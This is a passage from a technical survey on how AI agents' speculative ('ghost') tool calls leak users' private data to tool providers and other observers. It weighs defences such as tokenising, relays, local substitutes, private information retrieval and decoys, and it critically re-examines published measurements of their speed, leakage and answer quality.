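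Some values do affect the answer. To plan someone's savings, for example, a model needs their approximate income. For these values, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues add random noise, so that a monthly salary of $12,000 might become $11,500. Reversing the noise would require storing extra information, so this part of their method is closer to rewriting. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026) moves all dates by the same secret number of days. A model can still count the days between two appointments, and the user's device moves the dates back afterwards.

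A stand-in also has to be informative enough for the agent to work with. Xia and Park (2026), in *SlotGuard*, replace the file path

/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf

with

[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf

which hides the user, the company and the employee but still looks like a path to a PDF in a legal folder. They tested this on 200 short workflow tasks with four models. The models completed 89.5–100% of the tasks with these stand-ins and 93.5–100% with the real values. When a generic label such as "PATH" replaced each value, they completed only 2.5%.

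Like rewriting, tokenising protects only what the software finds. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) points out that a single missed name defeats it. The model must also reproduce the placeholders exactly. In *PromptGraph* (2026), if the model alters a placeholder or makes one up, the software leaves it unchanged instead of guessing which private value the model meant. That is the safe choice, but a tool call containing a broken placeholder will probably fail.

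### When to put the real value back

Most of these systems protect the user from the company that runs the language model, not from the tool provider. Mohammadi and colleagues leave that company out of their contract, so tokenising could add protection the contract lacks. But it doesn't help with ghost calls if the runtime restores the real values too early.

Anthropic's November 2025 post *Code execution with MCP* describes an agent that copies customers' contact details from a spreadsheet into Salesforce, a customer database. The client, the software that connects the model to its tools, replaces each email address with a placeholder such as [EMAIL_1] before the model sees it. When the model calls Salesforce with the placeholder, the client sends the real address instead.

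For an ordinary call this is the right design, because Salesforce needs the real addresses and the model doesn't. If the runtime sent the same call speculatively, however, the client would restore the addresses as the call left, and Salesforce would keep them even if the agent then dropped the plan. Who sees what depends on the moment of the swap:

| When the software restores the real value | What the model company sees | What the tool provider sees if the agent abandons the call |
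|---|---|---|
| Whenever a tool call leaves | Stand-in | Real value |
| Only after the agent commits to the call | Stand-in | Stand-in |
| Only in the final answer to the user | Stand-in | Stand-in |

To protect against ghost calls, the system must therefore wait until the agent commits to a call before restoring the real values. *BodhiPromptShield* restores values only for authorised tools, but a tool can be authorised before the agent has decided to use it. The component that holds the table or the key would also need to check whether the agent has committed to the call.

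### Which calls work with a stand-in

An early call that carries a stand-in value saves time only if the provider can answer it using the stand-in. This can work for looking up a record. Suppose a clinic encrypts every patient number before storing its appointments with an outside company. The agent expects to need the appointments of patient 4821907, so the runtime encrypts the number with the clinic's key, which gives 7350264, and sends the look-up early. The company returns the matching row, and the runtime decrypts it locally. If the agent abandons the call, the company knows only that someone looked up 7350264.

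The runtime can reuse the result without the difficulties of rewriting. It compares the early and committed calls inside the trusted system, where it has the real patient number for both, so it only needs to check that they match exactly. Records are also a good fit because agents predict these look-ups more accurately than web searches.

The arrangement works only if the provider files its records under the same stand-ins. A random token that changes with each session would match nothing in the clinic's database. If the provider stored the real patient numbers, an encrypted number would be worse than a meaningless token, because it looks genuine and the look-up might return another patient's appointments.

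Web search does not work with tokens in place of names. A search engine given "[PERSON_1] court records" would look for that literal text. Removing an unnecessary name is simpler than replacing it, and a search that needs the name has to wait. More often there is no name to replace. In "available apartments near me", the topic itself is sensitive, and replacing it with a token would leave nothing to search for. Tokenising can hide whom a call concerns but seldom its topic, so the clinic's host would still know that someone had looked up an appointment.

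Calls that act on the real value, such as sending an email to a customer, also have to wait for that value. Tokenising these calls amounts to deferring them with some of the preparation done in advance.

Tokenising appears to be untested on speculative calls, so all of this is inferred from how the systems work. None of the twelve policies that Mohammadi and colleagues compared uses it. Xia and Park measured leaks to the model company from an agent's transcripts, and Roy Chowdhury and colleagues studied ordinary prompts. Neither study gives a recovery rate for a tool provider that receives abandoned calls.

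### What repeated tokens reveal

If the same value always gets the same stand-in, an observer can tell which calls concern the same person. The clinic's host might see 7350264 in the oncology schedule every two weeks and later in a query about home nursing. It could learn a good deal about that patient without the name, and one identifying detail in any of the calls would identify the patient in all of them.

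Changing the stand-ins limits this tracking. Xia and Park use a new key for each session, so an observer can't directly match tokens across sessions, though the surrounding text may still connect them. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues keep one key per user, so a value encrypted today looks the same next year. The clinic's look-up would fail if the stand-in changed, so the stand-ins that work best for early look-ups are also the easiest to track.

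Restoring the real value after the commit can also reveal the value hidden in abandoned calls. Suppose an agent makes two early calls to a provider with [CLIENT_1] in place of a client's name, one for a credit check and one for a quote on debt advice. It abandons the quote and commits to the credit check, which requires the real name, so the runtime sends the credit check again with the name filled in. The provider can match this call to the earlier version by its timing and other arguments, learn who [CLIENT_1] is, and link the name to the abandoned query about debt advice.

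A runtime can prevent this by using a different stand-in in every early call, even for the same person. The provider could then link the credit check to the client, but it couldn't link the query about debt advice to them unless the timing of the calls revealed the connection. This works only where the provider doesn't need to recognise the stand-in, so it wouldn't work for the clinic's database.

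## Can a local proxy answer or relay the early call?

Another option is to send the call unchanged to a *proxy*, a program that sits between the agent and the provider. Proxies can do three different jobs, and the table shows what each kind would do with the early query about loan rates.

| Proxy | What it does with the query | What the loan service receives |
|---|---|---|
| Local substitute | Answers from data it already holds | Nothing |
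| Relay | Forwards the query from its own network address | The full query, without the user's address |
| Filter | Makes the query more general, then forwards it | A vaguer query, with the user's address |

### Answering the call locally

In Mohammadi and colleagues' design, the monitor passes the tool's name and arguments to a trusted local source, which returns a result without contacting anyone outside. The attacker's recovery rates with this defence look remarkable:

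| Tasks | Unrestricted speculation | Local substitute | No-speculation baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150, replayed calls | 0.104 | 0.000 | 0.080 |
| 30, real planner | 0.489 | 0.000 | 0.344 |
| 30 on health, employment and finance | 0.256 | 0.000 | 0.067 |
| 30, company systems | 1.00 | 0.000 | Not reported |
| 30, fixed plans | 0.967 | 0.422 | 0.444 |

The zeros are below the no-speculation baseline because the substitute also replaced the committed calls. When the agent commits to a call the substitute has already answered, the prototype keeps the local answer and never contacts the real provider. In a separate run of the 150 tasks, providers received an average of 0.00 calls per task, so the attacker had nothing to read.

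An attacker with nothing to read should still guess correctly about three times in the 450 trials on the 150 tasks, and about three times in the 90 trials on each set of 30. With the substitute, the attacker was never right on the 150 tasks or on the 30 with a real planner. The paper doesn't explain why. Perhaps the attacker declined to answer, or the scoring counted an empty record as a failure.

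The test with fixed plans is more informative because about one committed call per task still reached a provider. The attacker named 38 of 90 topics, compared with 40 from the committed calls alone, a difference that chance could easily explain. The substitute therefore prevented all 47 correct answers that ghost calls had added, whereas rewriting prevented 39 of them.

If a local proxy answers the early call, the provider should have no record of it, because the call stays inside the system. As with rewriting, this protection fails if the labeller marks a sensitive call as public.

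### Keeping the local answer or repeating the call

Keeping the local answer protects even the committed call, but the user may get stale or wrong information. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest a "cleaner refinement", in which the runtime repeats the call to the real provider once the agent commits to it. This changes what the provider learns:

| Method | Provider's record if the agent drops the call | Provider's record if the agent commits | Source of the final answer |
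|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the local answer | Nothing | Nothing | Local source |
| Repeat the call at the commit | Nothing | The full call | Real provider |
| Deferral | Nothing | The full call | Real provider |

Repeating the call should therefore leak about as much as deferring it, which is roughly as much as not speculating at all. On the 30 tasks with a real planner, the recovery rate would be about 0.34 instead of zero. Mohammadi and colleagues list repeating the call as a condition in one of their speed tests but report no result for it.

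Unlike deferral, answering locally gives the agent something to work with while it waits. Suppose a local copy of a tenancy guide lists the penalty for leaving early as two months' rent. The agent can draft its answer from that figure while the real search runs. If the search returns the same figure, the agent keeps the draft; otherwise it has to revise it.

Any further call the agent makes based on the local answer is also speculative. If the agent sees the two-month figure and then makes a query about borrowing that amount, the runtime has to keep that query local too until the agent commits to it.

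There is little evidence about whether a local proxy's answers are good enough, because in the one test of task success, the agent's answers hardly depended on what the tools returned.

The paper's technical notes list a randomness setting for "internal-substitute generation", which suggests that a language model wrote the local answers instead of looking them up. An invented table of loan rates would pass the privacy test as well as a real one, but it would mislead the user. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that task success depends on the quality of the substitute.

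### What a local source can hold

A substitute works best when the user already has the data or when a stored copy stays correct for a long time. These are some examples:

| Early call | Possible local source | How well it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an appointment | Synchronised copy of the calendar | Well, if the copy is recent |
| Search company documents | Index on the company's own server | Well |
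| Find the rules on ending a lease | Stored copy of the law and official guides | Usually well, if it covers the right place and date |
| Reopen a web page | Cached copy | Well for reference pages, badly for news |
| Check typical loan rates | Table downloaded every morning | Well enough for a rough figure |
| Find apartments available now | None | Badly, because listings change constantly |
| Get a hotel's current price | None | Badly, because the price may change before the user books |

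Downloading a local copy can also reveal the same interest as the original call. If the runtime downloads the table of loan rates when a tenant asks about a lease, the loan service learns that someone may want to borrow. Downloading the table every morning for all users avoids this, because the download doesn't depend on what any one of them asks. The runtime therefore has to decide what to store before it knows what the user will ask.

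Agents may be able to avoid many outside requests. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) examines what an eavesdropper can infer from the list of websites an agent visits. The paper recommends using broad sources such as Wikipedia, or the model's own knowledge, when visiting a specialised site would reveal private information about the user.

In one test, the researchers limited the agent to a fraction of its usual sites. With 10% of the sites, the score for reconstructing the user's request fell from 0.415 to 0.225, while a language model's usefulness rating of the agent's reports barely changed, from 8.55 to 8.54. Usefulness dropped noticeably only at about 2% of the sites, to 7.65. Many sites offer similar information for research reports like these, but an agent that needs one particular hotel's price can't choose among sites in this way.

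Local data can still leak through a later web search. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), which reviews attacks on research agents, notes that the more capable agents in the MosaicLeaks tests tended to put more context into their queries and so leaked more. A runtime that answers some calls locally therefore has to check outgoing calls too.

### Hiding who is asking

A relay is useful when the runtime needs an answer from outside. It forwards the call from its own network address, so the provider sees the call's contents but not where it came from. Web browsers have developed this approach the most, partly because their early requests caused privacy problems.

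Krishnan and Monrose reconstructed searches from copies of a cache. They also tested an attack that needed no access to the server's files. The attacker chose a search term, recorded which sites a browser would look up when it loaded the results page, and then asked the target server about those sites from outside. If the server had cached many of them at the same moment, someone had probably made that search.

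The median success rate was 88% with early look-ups and 5% without them. The 5% figure is an estimate because the researchers had to assume how often people click on each result.

The attack exposed the searches of everyone who used the server, but not who had made each one. Krishnan and Monrose therefore suggested that worried users switch to a large public look-up service, where their searches would be mixed with many other people's. A relay offers similar protection if enough people use it.

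Chrome's relay also hides the early look-ups themselves. Hempenius, Baheux and Buettner, in *Private prefetch proxy in Chrome*, describe how the browser fetches a page before the user clicks on its link:

1. Chrome asks the relay to open a connection to the site. The relay learns the site's host name.
2. Chrome and the site set up encryption through that connection, so the relay can't read the page's full address or its contents.
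3. Chrome requests the page without cookies, the small files that sites use to recognise returning visitors, and sends only limited details about the browser.
4. The site returns the page to the relay's address. It can tell which country the user is in, because the relay uses an address from the same country.
5. Chrome adds the page to its normal cache only if the user clicks on the link.

In Hempenius and colleagues' experiments, the main content of prefetched pages appeared 20–30% sooner, and sites typically received less than 2% more page requests.

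The early request is also hidden from the local network. According to Google's *Private prefetch proxy in Chrome for network administrators*, the browser makes no visible address look-up when it prefetches a page through the relay. A school or company that blocks certain sites can ask Chrome to make the look-up when the user clicks, and Chrome then waits for the reply before showing the page.

### Tools that need a login

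Chrome uses the relay only for sites where the user has no cookies or other stored data. If it finds a cookie for part of a page, it still makes the request without the cookie but doesn't use the response. Hempenius and colleagues hope to include sites where the user has such data, but say those sites would probably have to opt in or change their pages.

This restriction would exclude many of the tools that agents use. A calendar or customer database must identify the account to return the right records, and the access token in the call identifies it whatever network address the call comes from. For such tools, a relay hides little more than the user's location.

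Public search is a better fit, although many search services require a paid account. Changing the network address does little for someone with a personal account, and a company account shared by thousands of people already works like a relay.

The content of a request matters more for agents than for browsers, because a tool call often contains information about the user, while a request for a public web page seldom does. A search for "current personal loan rates" is fairly harmless if the lender can't tell who sent it, but a search for a named person's court records identifies that person whatever address it comes from.

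A relay also has to keep the provider from linking calls to each other. If the search for apartments and the search on tenants' rights arrive through the same connection, the provider can still tell that they concern one person. If the runtime repeats an anonymous early call under the user's account after the commit, the provider may match the two calls by their wording and timing.

Nobody seems to have tested a relay on speculative tool calls. A relay would probably score the same as unrestricted speculation in *Ghost Tool Calls*, because the attacker's task there is to name the topic and a relay leaves the arguments unchanged. That score would not measure how much harder a relay makes it to connect the topic to a person, which is its benefit.

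### The relay as a new observer

A relay that can read the calls can learn more than any one provider. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, distinguish a tool server, which sees only the calls it receives, from a central gateway, which sees them all. They created 1,000 fictional users with 17 personal attributes each, had an agent carry out four tasks for each user, and asked language models to infer the attributes from the calls and their results.

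With all the calls from one task, the models got 26.25% of the attributes right, compared with 17.97% when they guessed without seeing any calls. With all four tasks linked to the same user, they got 32.77%. The models rarely recovered specific identifiers. However, these were ordinary calls, and a gateway that handled speculative calls would also see all the calls that turned out to be wrong guesses.

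Chrome avoids most of this problem because its relay can't read the pages. But a relay that can't read a call can't rewrite it or check its labels, so if an agent needs both rewriting and a relay, the trusted system should rewrite the call and then encrypt it for the relay to forward. The relay's operator could still see which provider each call goes to. If one company ran the agent and another ran the relay, the relay's records would at least be separate from the user's identity, unless the companies shared that information.

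### Hiding the query from the server

*Private information retrieval* (PIR) lets someone fetch an item from a database without revealing which item it was. In a simple version, the user wants item *i* from a list of items *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. The user sends an encrypted number *b* for each item, which is 1 for item *i* and 0 for all the others. The server multiplies each item by its encrypted number and adds up the results:

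b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ = xᵢ

The encryption lets the server do this arithmetic without decrypting anything, so it returns the item without learning which one it was. The server has to include every item, because leaving one out would require knowing that the user didn't want it. *PIR-RAG* (2025) reduces this work by grouping documents by topic and fetching a whole group privately.

Newer systems are fast enough for an agent that already waits seconds for a model. *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* (2026) tests a related form of encrypted document search. The protected step took 0.12 to 0.57 seconds, depending on the number of candidate documents, compared with 9 milliseconds for an ordinary search. The protection added 2.1–9.8% to the total time for an answer. Each search also transferred megabytes of data, up to 13.65 MB in the largest setting.

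The bigger obstacle is that the provider has to take part. In systems such as *PILLAR* (2026), which applies PIR to document search for language models, the server that holds the documents must run part of the protocol. An agent can't make an ordinary search engine or loan-rates service do this. A company could use PIR on its own document collection to keep the server's logs from showing what employees were looking for. The logs would still show that someone used the server, which is revealing if it holds only documents about cancer.

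### Hiding a query among decoys

Decoy queries need no cooperation from the provider. After AOL released the searches of 650,000 users in 2006, researchers launched a browser extension that sent random searches alongside the user's own. *TrackMeNot* (2011) describes a redesigned version whose queries search engines did not detect as automated. But *TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all* (2012) shows that an observer could pick out a substantial share of the real queries by grouping them all by meaning, because a person's searches tend to be about related things, unlike random ones.

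*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* applies the idea to agents. For each real request, a language model writes decoys on related subjects, and the agent carries them all out at the same time. One decoy reduced the eavesdropper's score for reconstructing the request from 0.415 to 0.190. Adding more helped little; the score was 0.210 with three decoys and 0.175 with five. Each decoy adds the model and tool costs of another agent run. The eavesdropper saw only the names of websites, so a provider that could read the queries would probably find the real one more easily.

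An agent that speculates already sends about seven unused queries for every useful one, but these don't make good decoys because they tend to point towards the user's situation. The runtime chose them because they seemed likely for this particular user, whereas a good decoy has to be plausible for someone else.

### Filtering calls at the edge of the home

A filter can run outside the agent, on a separate device. At USENIX's 2026 conference on privacy engineering, Shabista and colleagues presented a "Tool Call Sanitizer" that runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. It intercepts a smart-home agent's outgoing requests and makes them less specific before they reach outside services. In their example, the agent requests the weather at a doctor's office, and the sanitizer could replace the exact coordinates with a wider area. The weather service would still see the home's network address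 and any account details in the call.

The summary of their five-minute talk describes the sanitiser as a working system but gives no measurements, only a target of "significant reduction in data leakage with minimal degradation in task utility". No later results appear to be available, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

Running the filter on a separate device helps with speculative calls because the runtime compares the early and committed calls before the filter changes them. They can still match exactly even if the filter would word the same query differently the second time. However, the runtime may have no record that the stored result answers a more general query than the one it sent, so it could treat a city's forecast as the forecast for one street.

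The device also has to receive the calls in readable form. Most agents encrypt requests before sending them, so they have to pass their calls to the device before encryption. Unless the agent marks early calls as speculative, the device can't distinguish them from other calls and hold only those until the commit.

### Keeping users' stores apart

A local store shared by several people can leak data between them. Song and colleagues measured this in SPECMEM, which drafts a user's next call from similar past ones. When all the simulated users shared one store that kept learning from new calls, between 14% and 68% of the drafts served to a user came from someone else's history. The proportion rose as users' tasks became more alike.

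The figure shows where the drafts came from but not how many contained private information. Suppose two doctors use the same agent and one has just looked up a patient. The runtime could reuse that call as a draft for the other doctor and send it early, including the patient's name. The provider would receive the first doctor's query under the second doctor's account, and the second doctor might see the result.

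Giving each user a separate store protected privacy by removing this route, and it made the drafts only slightly less accurate. The average draft matched about 20 tokens of the real call with either design, and the shared store was ahead by about 0.15 tokens. The shared store also did slightly better, by 1.3–7.2%, in a test designed to favour separate stores, where users had the same tasks but different personal details.

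SPECMEM's separation is incomplete, however. When a user has no history, or nothing in it resembles the new request, the system falls back on a small shared store of other users' past calls. If that store has no match either, the system drafts only the tool's name and leaves the arguments blank. A more private version would skip the shared store and use the blank draft, but new users' calls would be slower until they had built up some history.

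The same separation makes sense for a local substitute that stores results. Calendars, emails and customer records should stay in each user's own store. Users could share copies of public pages, but if the runtime adds a page whenever someone requests it, a fast response may reveal to another user that someone has already requested that page. Downloading shared pages on a fixed schedule avoids this, because the store's contents then don't depend on what users request.

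## How much speed is left once a defence is on?

An early call saves time only if the agent commits to it, and the saving can't exceed the time the tool ran while the agent was still deciding. If a tool takes time T, the overlap window is W, and the agent commits to the call with probability *p*, the expected saving is

p · min(T, W)

where min means the smaller of the two. This is the earlier formula for the average turn, rearranged, with W equal to the main model's time minus the predictor's.

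Deferral removes the saving for every call it holds. With rewriting or a local substitute, the agent can use the early result only with some probability *r*, so the expected saving is

p · r · min(T, W)

The table applies this to the search on tenants' rights, with a tool that takes four seconds, an overlap window of five seconds and an even chance that the agent commits to the call. All the numbers are invented.

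| Treatment of the early search | Chance the result is usable | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| Sent unchanged | 1 | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 s |
| Held until the commit | No early result | 0 s |
| Rewritten | 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 4 = 1.2 s |
| Answered locally | 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 4 = 0.8 s |

The value of *r* depends mostly on the tool. It is close to 1 for a city's weather forecast and close to 0 for a list of available apartments.

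A policy that holds only unlikely calls can keep most of the time saved even when it holds most of the calls. Suppose the agent will commit to exactly one of eight early searches, where one has a probability of 0.65 and the other seven have 0.05 each. Sending all eight saves four seconds. Holding the seven unlikely ones still saves 0.65 × 4 = 2.6 seconds on average, if the planner's estimates are accurate.

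Checking a call before sending it shortens the overlap window. If the check takes time *d*, the saving becomes p · r · min(T, W − d). In the example, the tool would finish a second before the commit, so a check of up to one second does not reduce the saving. Li and Xu's rewriter takes about two milliseconds.

The zero for deferral covers only the tool's running time. A runtime can still prepare a deferred call in advance, as Hooper and colleagues' runtime does.

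### Why average times mislead

Tool times vary so much that putting averages into the formula can give a badly wrong answer. On BrowseComp, Bai and colleagues measured a mean tool time of 8.92 seconds, but a correct guess hid only 1.03 seconds on average. In 36% of turns, the tool took less than 0.72 seconds, the average time the runtime needed to make its guess, so there was no wait left to hide. Only 17% of tool calls took two seconds or more. A few very long waits pulled up the average, but the runtime could hide only the part that overlapped with the model's reasoning. Calculating min(T, W) for each call and then averaging the results therefore gives a better estimate of the saving.

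Ye and colleagues allow for variation by treating each duration as random, with an exponential distribution. If the main step takes G on average and the guess takes g, they prove that a correct guess saves an average of

G² / (G + g)

With averages of six seconds and one second, that comes to 5.1 seconds. But the proof counts the whole head start as time saved. If the early call finishes before the main step confirms the guess, the agent still has to wait for confirmation, so the real saving is smaller.

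The model can also underestimate the time a local substitute saves. If a web search takes 20 seconds and the overlap window is five seconds, sending the search early saves five seconds, while a usable local answer that arrives within the window saves all 20. But an agent that doesn't speculate could get most of that benefit by checking the same local source after the commit.

Making guesses adds overhead. Bai and colleagues' break-even rule says speculation is worthwhile only if the average time saved per turn exceeds the average overhead. A defence that lowers *r* reduces the saving but not the overhead, so speculation that was barely worthwhile can become slower than waiting.

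### How much speed deferral can cost

If a defence holds every outside call, the most time it can fail to save is the time the agent spends on tools. If tools take a share *f* of the total running time, hiding all of that time would make the agent at most 1 / (1 − f) times as fast. On BrowseComp, tools took 36.6% of the time, so the agent could run at most 1.58 times as fast.

Agents that reason at length have much less speed to lose. *ETA* reports that tools took only 4.1% of the time in a set of airline and retail tasks, so perfect overlap could make the agent at most 1.043 times as fast. Deferral would therefore slow such an agent very little.

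Holding a call would lose more time in a runtime like ETA's, which cuts the reasoning short once an early result arrives. On the tasks measured, cutting it short reduced total time by 25% compared with the strongest speculative system tested. If the runtime held the call, no early result would arrive and the reasoning would run to its usual end.

### Measured times with one search tool

Only Mohammadi and colleagues have timed these defences on speculative calls. In their first test, the runtime sent real searches to DuckDuckGo while the planner was choosing its final plan. They ran 30 tasks three times under each policy:

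| Policy | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-speculation baseline | 8.39 s | 10.77 s | 11.56 s |
| Unrestricted speculation | 7.94 s | 10.37 s | 14.22 s |
| Rewriting | 8.04 s | 10.89 s | 13.25 s |
| Local substitute | 8.45 s | 13.01 s | 15.77 s |

Unrestricted speculation saved 0.45 seconds at the median, or 5.4%. Rewriting kept 0.35 seconds of that, while the local substitute was slightly slower than not speculating.

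The results look worse for the slowest runs. At the 95th percentile, rewriting no longer saved time, and the local substitute took more than two seconds longer than the baseline. The 99th percentile is at best a rough guide because it depends on only the slowest one or two of 90 runs. The local substitute's figure also excludes a run that a delay at the model provider stretched to 223 seconds.

The paper reports that, with unrestricted speculation, the planner spent an average of 5.48 seconds proposing early calls and 2.50 seconds choosing its plan, while the early searches took 0.35 seconds. In the model's terms, T was 0.35 seconds and W was 2.50 seconds, so speculation could hide only about 0.35 seconds. The measured saving was larger. Comparing a median with an average may explain the gap, but a difference of a tenth of a second, such as the one between rewriting and unrestricted speculation,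 is too small to rely on.

The two planning stages and the searches add up to 8.33 seconds, close to the baseline's median of 8.39, so the baseline agent probably spent time proposing early calls too, even though it never sent them. An agent built without speculation could skip that stage and might finish in about three seconds, although choosing a plan could take longer without a list of proposals. If it did finish that quickly, speculation made this agent much slower, with or without a defence. A faster predictor would avoid the problem. Bai and colleagues' guesses took about 0.35 seconds each when the runtime reused the model's earlier work.

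Surprisingly, a local answer took longer than a web search. Mohammadi and colleagues say that local substitutes shift the overlap window. The paper's settings suggest that a language model wrote the answers, which could easily have taken longer than the search. Looking up a stored page should be much faster.

### Measured times with several tools

The second speed test used 30 tasks that each triggered at least three early calls in parallel, such as a web search, a calendar look-up and a customer look-up. The planner took about 1.4 seconds to choose its plan, long enough for all the early calls to finish. The median time without speculation was 5.00 seconds.

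| Policy | Time saved at the median | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral (Gate) | 12.9% | 4.36 s |
| Field-level taint | 12.4% | 4.38 s |
| Unrestricted speculation | 12.3% | 4.38 s |
| Rewriting | 11.3% | 4.44 s |
| Local substitute | 9.6% | 4.52 s |

The paper gives the time for unrestricted speculation. The other times follow from the percentages.

More tool time overlapped with planning here, so speculation saved more. But for rewriting and local substitutes, the test mainly measures the delay the defence adds. The paper describes no step in which the agent checks whether a general or local result is good enough and repeats the call if it isn't. In practice, that step would lower *r* and reduce the savings.

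### The deferral figure is hard to believe

A policy that delays calls should not save more time than one that sends them all immediately. In a related test on nine tasks, Gate held back 93.8% of early calls. The call counts from that test allow a rough estimate of how much of the time saving should have remained.

Unrestricted speculation sent 11.67 calls per task, so Gate can have released only about 0.7 of them early. Gate sent 1.81 calls per task in total, so about 1.1 went out after the commit. The baseline agent needed 1.41 calls per task. If the agent needed the same calls with Gate, about three quarters of them went out too late to save any time. Gate should then keep roughly a quarter of the benefit, or about 3% instead of 12.9% in the test with several tools.

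The planner may have been more confident on the tasks with several tools, in which case Gate would have released more of the useful calls. That could have brought Gate's saving close to that of unrestricted speculation, and chance could account for the rest.

Another possibility is that the test didn't count the time that held calls took after the commit. The paper leaves this unclear because it breaks down the time by stage only for unrestricted speculation, where no tool time remained after the commit.

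The call counts give mixed evidence on whether Gate eventually sends the calls it holds. In the run of 150 tasks with fresh guesses, Gate sent 0.42 calls per task, less than half of the roughly 0.9 that the agent committed to when the researchers replayed those tasks, so some held calls apparently never went out. On the nine tasks, however, Gate sent more calls than the baseline, as it should if it releases held calls at the commit.

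Mohammadi and colleagues list the program that ran the test among their published files, so reading its timing code could settle the question. Until someone does that, the 12.9% is not good evidence that deferral preserves speed. The same doubt applies to the result for field-level taint, because that policy also stops calls that the agent may later need.

### Differences smaller than the noise

Even apart from this problem, the policies are too close to rank. In the test with several tools, all five medians lie within 0.16 seconds. Chance produced a larger gap in the nine-task test. Its runtime did not overlap early calls with planning, and the read-only rule had nothing to block, so the rule and unrestricted speculation treated calls identically. Their medians differed by 0.30 seconds (8.29 and 8.58 seconds). That test's times are noisier, however, because it had only 27 runs per policy,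 compared with 90 in each of the other two.

*ETA* gives similar reason for caution, from a larger test of 155 tasks. In three comparisons that were expected to show no difference in speed, it measured differences ranging from 5.5% slower to 2.5% faster. A gap of one to three percentage points between policies on 30 tasks could therefore easily be chance.

Mohammadi and colleagues describe their times as "ordinal policy costs, not production speedups", meaning that the times rank the policies but don't show how much speed a deployed agent would gain. The data hardly support even a ranking, but they do suggest that rewriting need not add much delay, at least when the agent accepts the general result.

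### How many calls still go out

The policies differ much more clearly in the number of calls that outside providers receive per task:

| Policy | 30 tasks, fixed plans | 9 tasks, real planner | 150 tasks, fresh guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted speculation | 4.03 | 11.67 | 8.17 |
| Rewriting | 3.73 | 10.19 | 6.60 |
| Local substitute | 1.03 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Deferral (Gate) | Not tested | 1.81 | 0.42 |
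| Refusal | 1.03 | 1.48 | 0.43 |
| No-speculation baseline | 1.03 | 1.41 | Not reported |

Rewriting barely reduces the number of calls. On the nine tasks, agents using it made about seven times as many calls as an agent without speculation. On AgentDojo, they made slightly more than agents with unrestricted speculation (5.12 against 5.02). If a provider charges per call or limits calls per account, rewriting therefore does little to reduce the money or quota spent on wrong guesses. Deferral and local substitutes avoid most of these extra calls, although a substitute has running costs of its own.

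Extra calls also slow a task down if the runtime has to wait for them. In the test with fixed plans, which used simulated tools, a task took 614 milliseconds with unrestricted speculation and 197 without it. Keeping calls inside the system with the local substitute didn't make them faster in this simulation. A task still took 615 milliseconds, even though only about one call per task reached a provider.

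### Whether the answers get worse

A defence could keep its speed by giving the agent poorer information. Mohammadi and colleagues checked for this only on the 30 tasks about health, employment and finance. They ran each task three times under each policy, and the language model judge scored each run from 0 to 1. The judge appears to have given half marks, because an average of 0.794 over 90 runs comes to 71.5 points.

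| Policy | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No-speculation baseline | 0.833 | 0.783–0.878 |
| Rewriting | 0.794 | 0.744–0.844 |
| Deferral (Gate) | 0.794 | 0.739–0.850 |
| Local substitute | 0.794 | 0.739–0.850 |
| Unrestricted speculation | 0.783 | 0.733–0.833 |

The other seven policies scored about the same, and all the intervals overlap. That makes a collapse in quality unlikely on these tasks, but it doesn't show that the policies are equally good. Based on the intervals, rewriting could raise the score by up to about three points out of 100 compared with not speculating, or lower it by up to about eleven. Even this range is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if three runs of the same task were three different tasks.

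Saving half a second would not justify an eleven-point loss. Narrowing the margin of error to ±3 points would take about 500 runs per policy instead of 90, on tasks where a bad search result leads to a bad answer.

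## What can an observer still learn with a defence in place?

A defence that acts only on early calls can't hide committed calls. In the lease example, the search provider still receives the query on tenants' rights because the agent needs the answer.

In Mohammadi and colleagues' tests, an attacker who saw only the committed calls identified the topic in 7–44% of trials, depending on the tasks. An operator who sends committed calls in full to get precise answers has to accept roughly this much leakage.

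Those figures describe a tool provider that reads whole calls. Other observers see less, and some attackers know more.

### Logs and shared caches

Mohammadi and colleagues also tested three other observers. The rates below are averages over all twelve policies, including those that send almost nothing, so they are lower than the rates for unrestricted speculation.

| Observer | What the attacker saw | Topics recovered |
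|---|---|---|
| Tool provider | The full call | 0.26 |
| Reader of the runtime's log | Tool name, shortened arguments, the monitor's decision, rough duration | 0.24 |
| Network watcher | Host, port, message size, timing | 0.04 |
| Another user of a shared cache, given the possible topics | Which test queries were already in the cache | 9 of 9 |
| The same user, without that help | The same | 0 of 9 |

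Keeping only the first 20 characters of each argument in the log did little to hide the topic. "Available apartments near me" becomes "available apartments", and "current personal loan rates" becomes "current personal loa". Search queries are short and their subject tends to appear early, so hiding the topic requires leaving the arguments out of the log altogether.

The average doesn't show how well a log reader does against each defence. With a local substitute, the provider receives nothing, but the log may still contain an entry for the call. Under the contract, the log should record only the transformed arguments. If it had kept the originals, the log reader would probably have scored higher than the provider, because several policies hide calls from the provider alone. The log also shows which calls the monitor changed or held, which no provider sees directly.

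A shared cache leaks differently, because a query that returns unusually fast has probably already been made by someone else. The researchers simulated this by telling the attacker whether each test query was in the cache. When they wrote the test queries themselves, knowing the possible topics, the attack identified all nine. It failed every time it had to learn from other tasks which queries went with which topic.

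The failure was nearly inevitable. Each topic appeared in only one task, so holding back that task for the test removed the only example of its topic. The result is therefore weak evidence of how hard a real attack would be.

Attackers can also build up a guess piece by piece. *Mirage* (2026) describes attacks on another kind of shared cache, in which a language model's server keeps its work on earlier prompts. One attack, PromptPeek, recovers other users' prompts by trying possible continuations and watching how the cache responds. Giving each user a separate cache stops this, but users then lose the time saved by sharing.

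### Why one network attack fails and another succeeds

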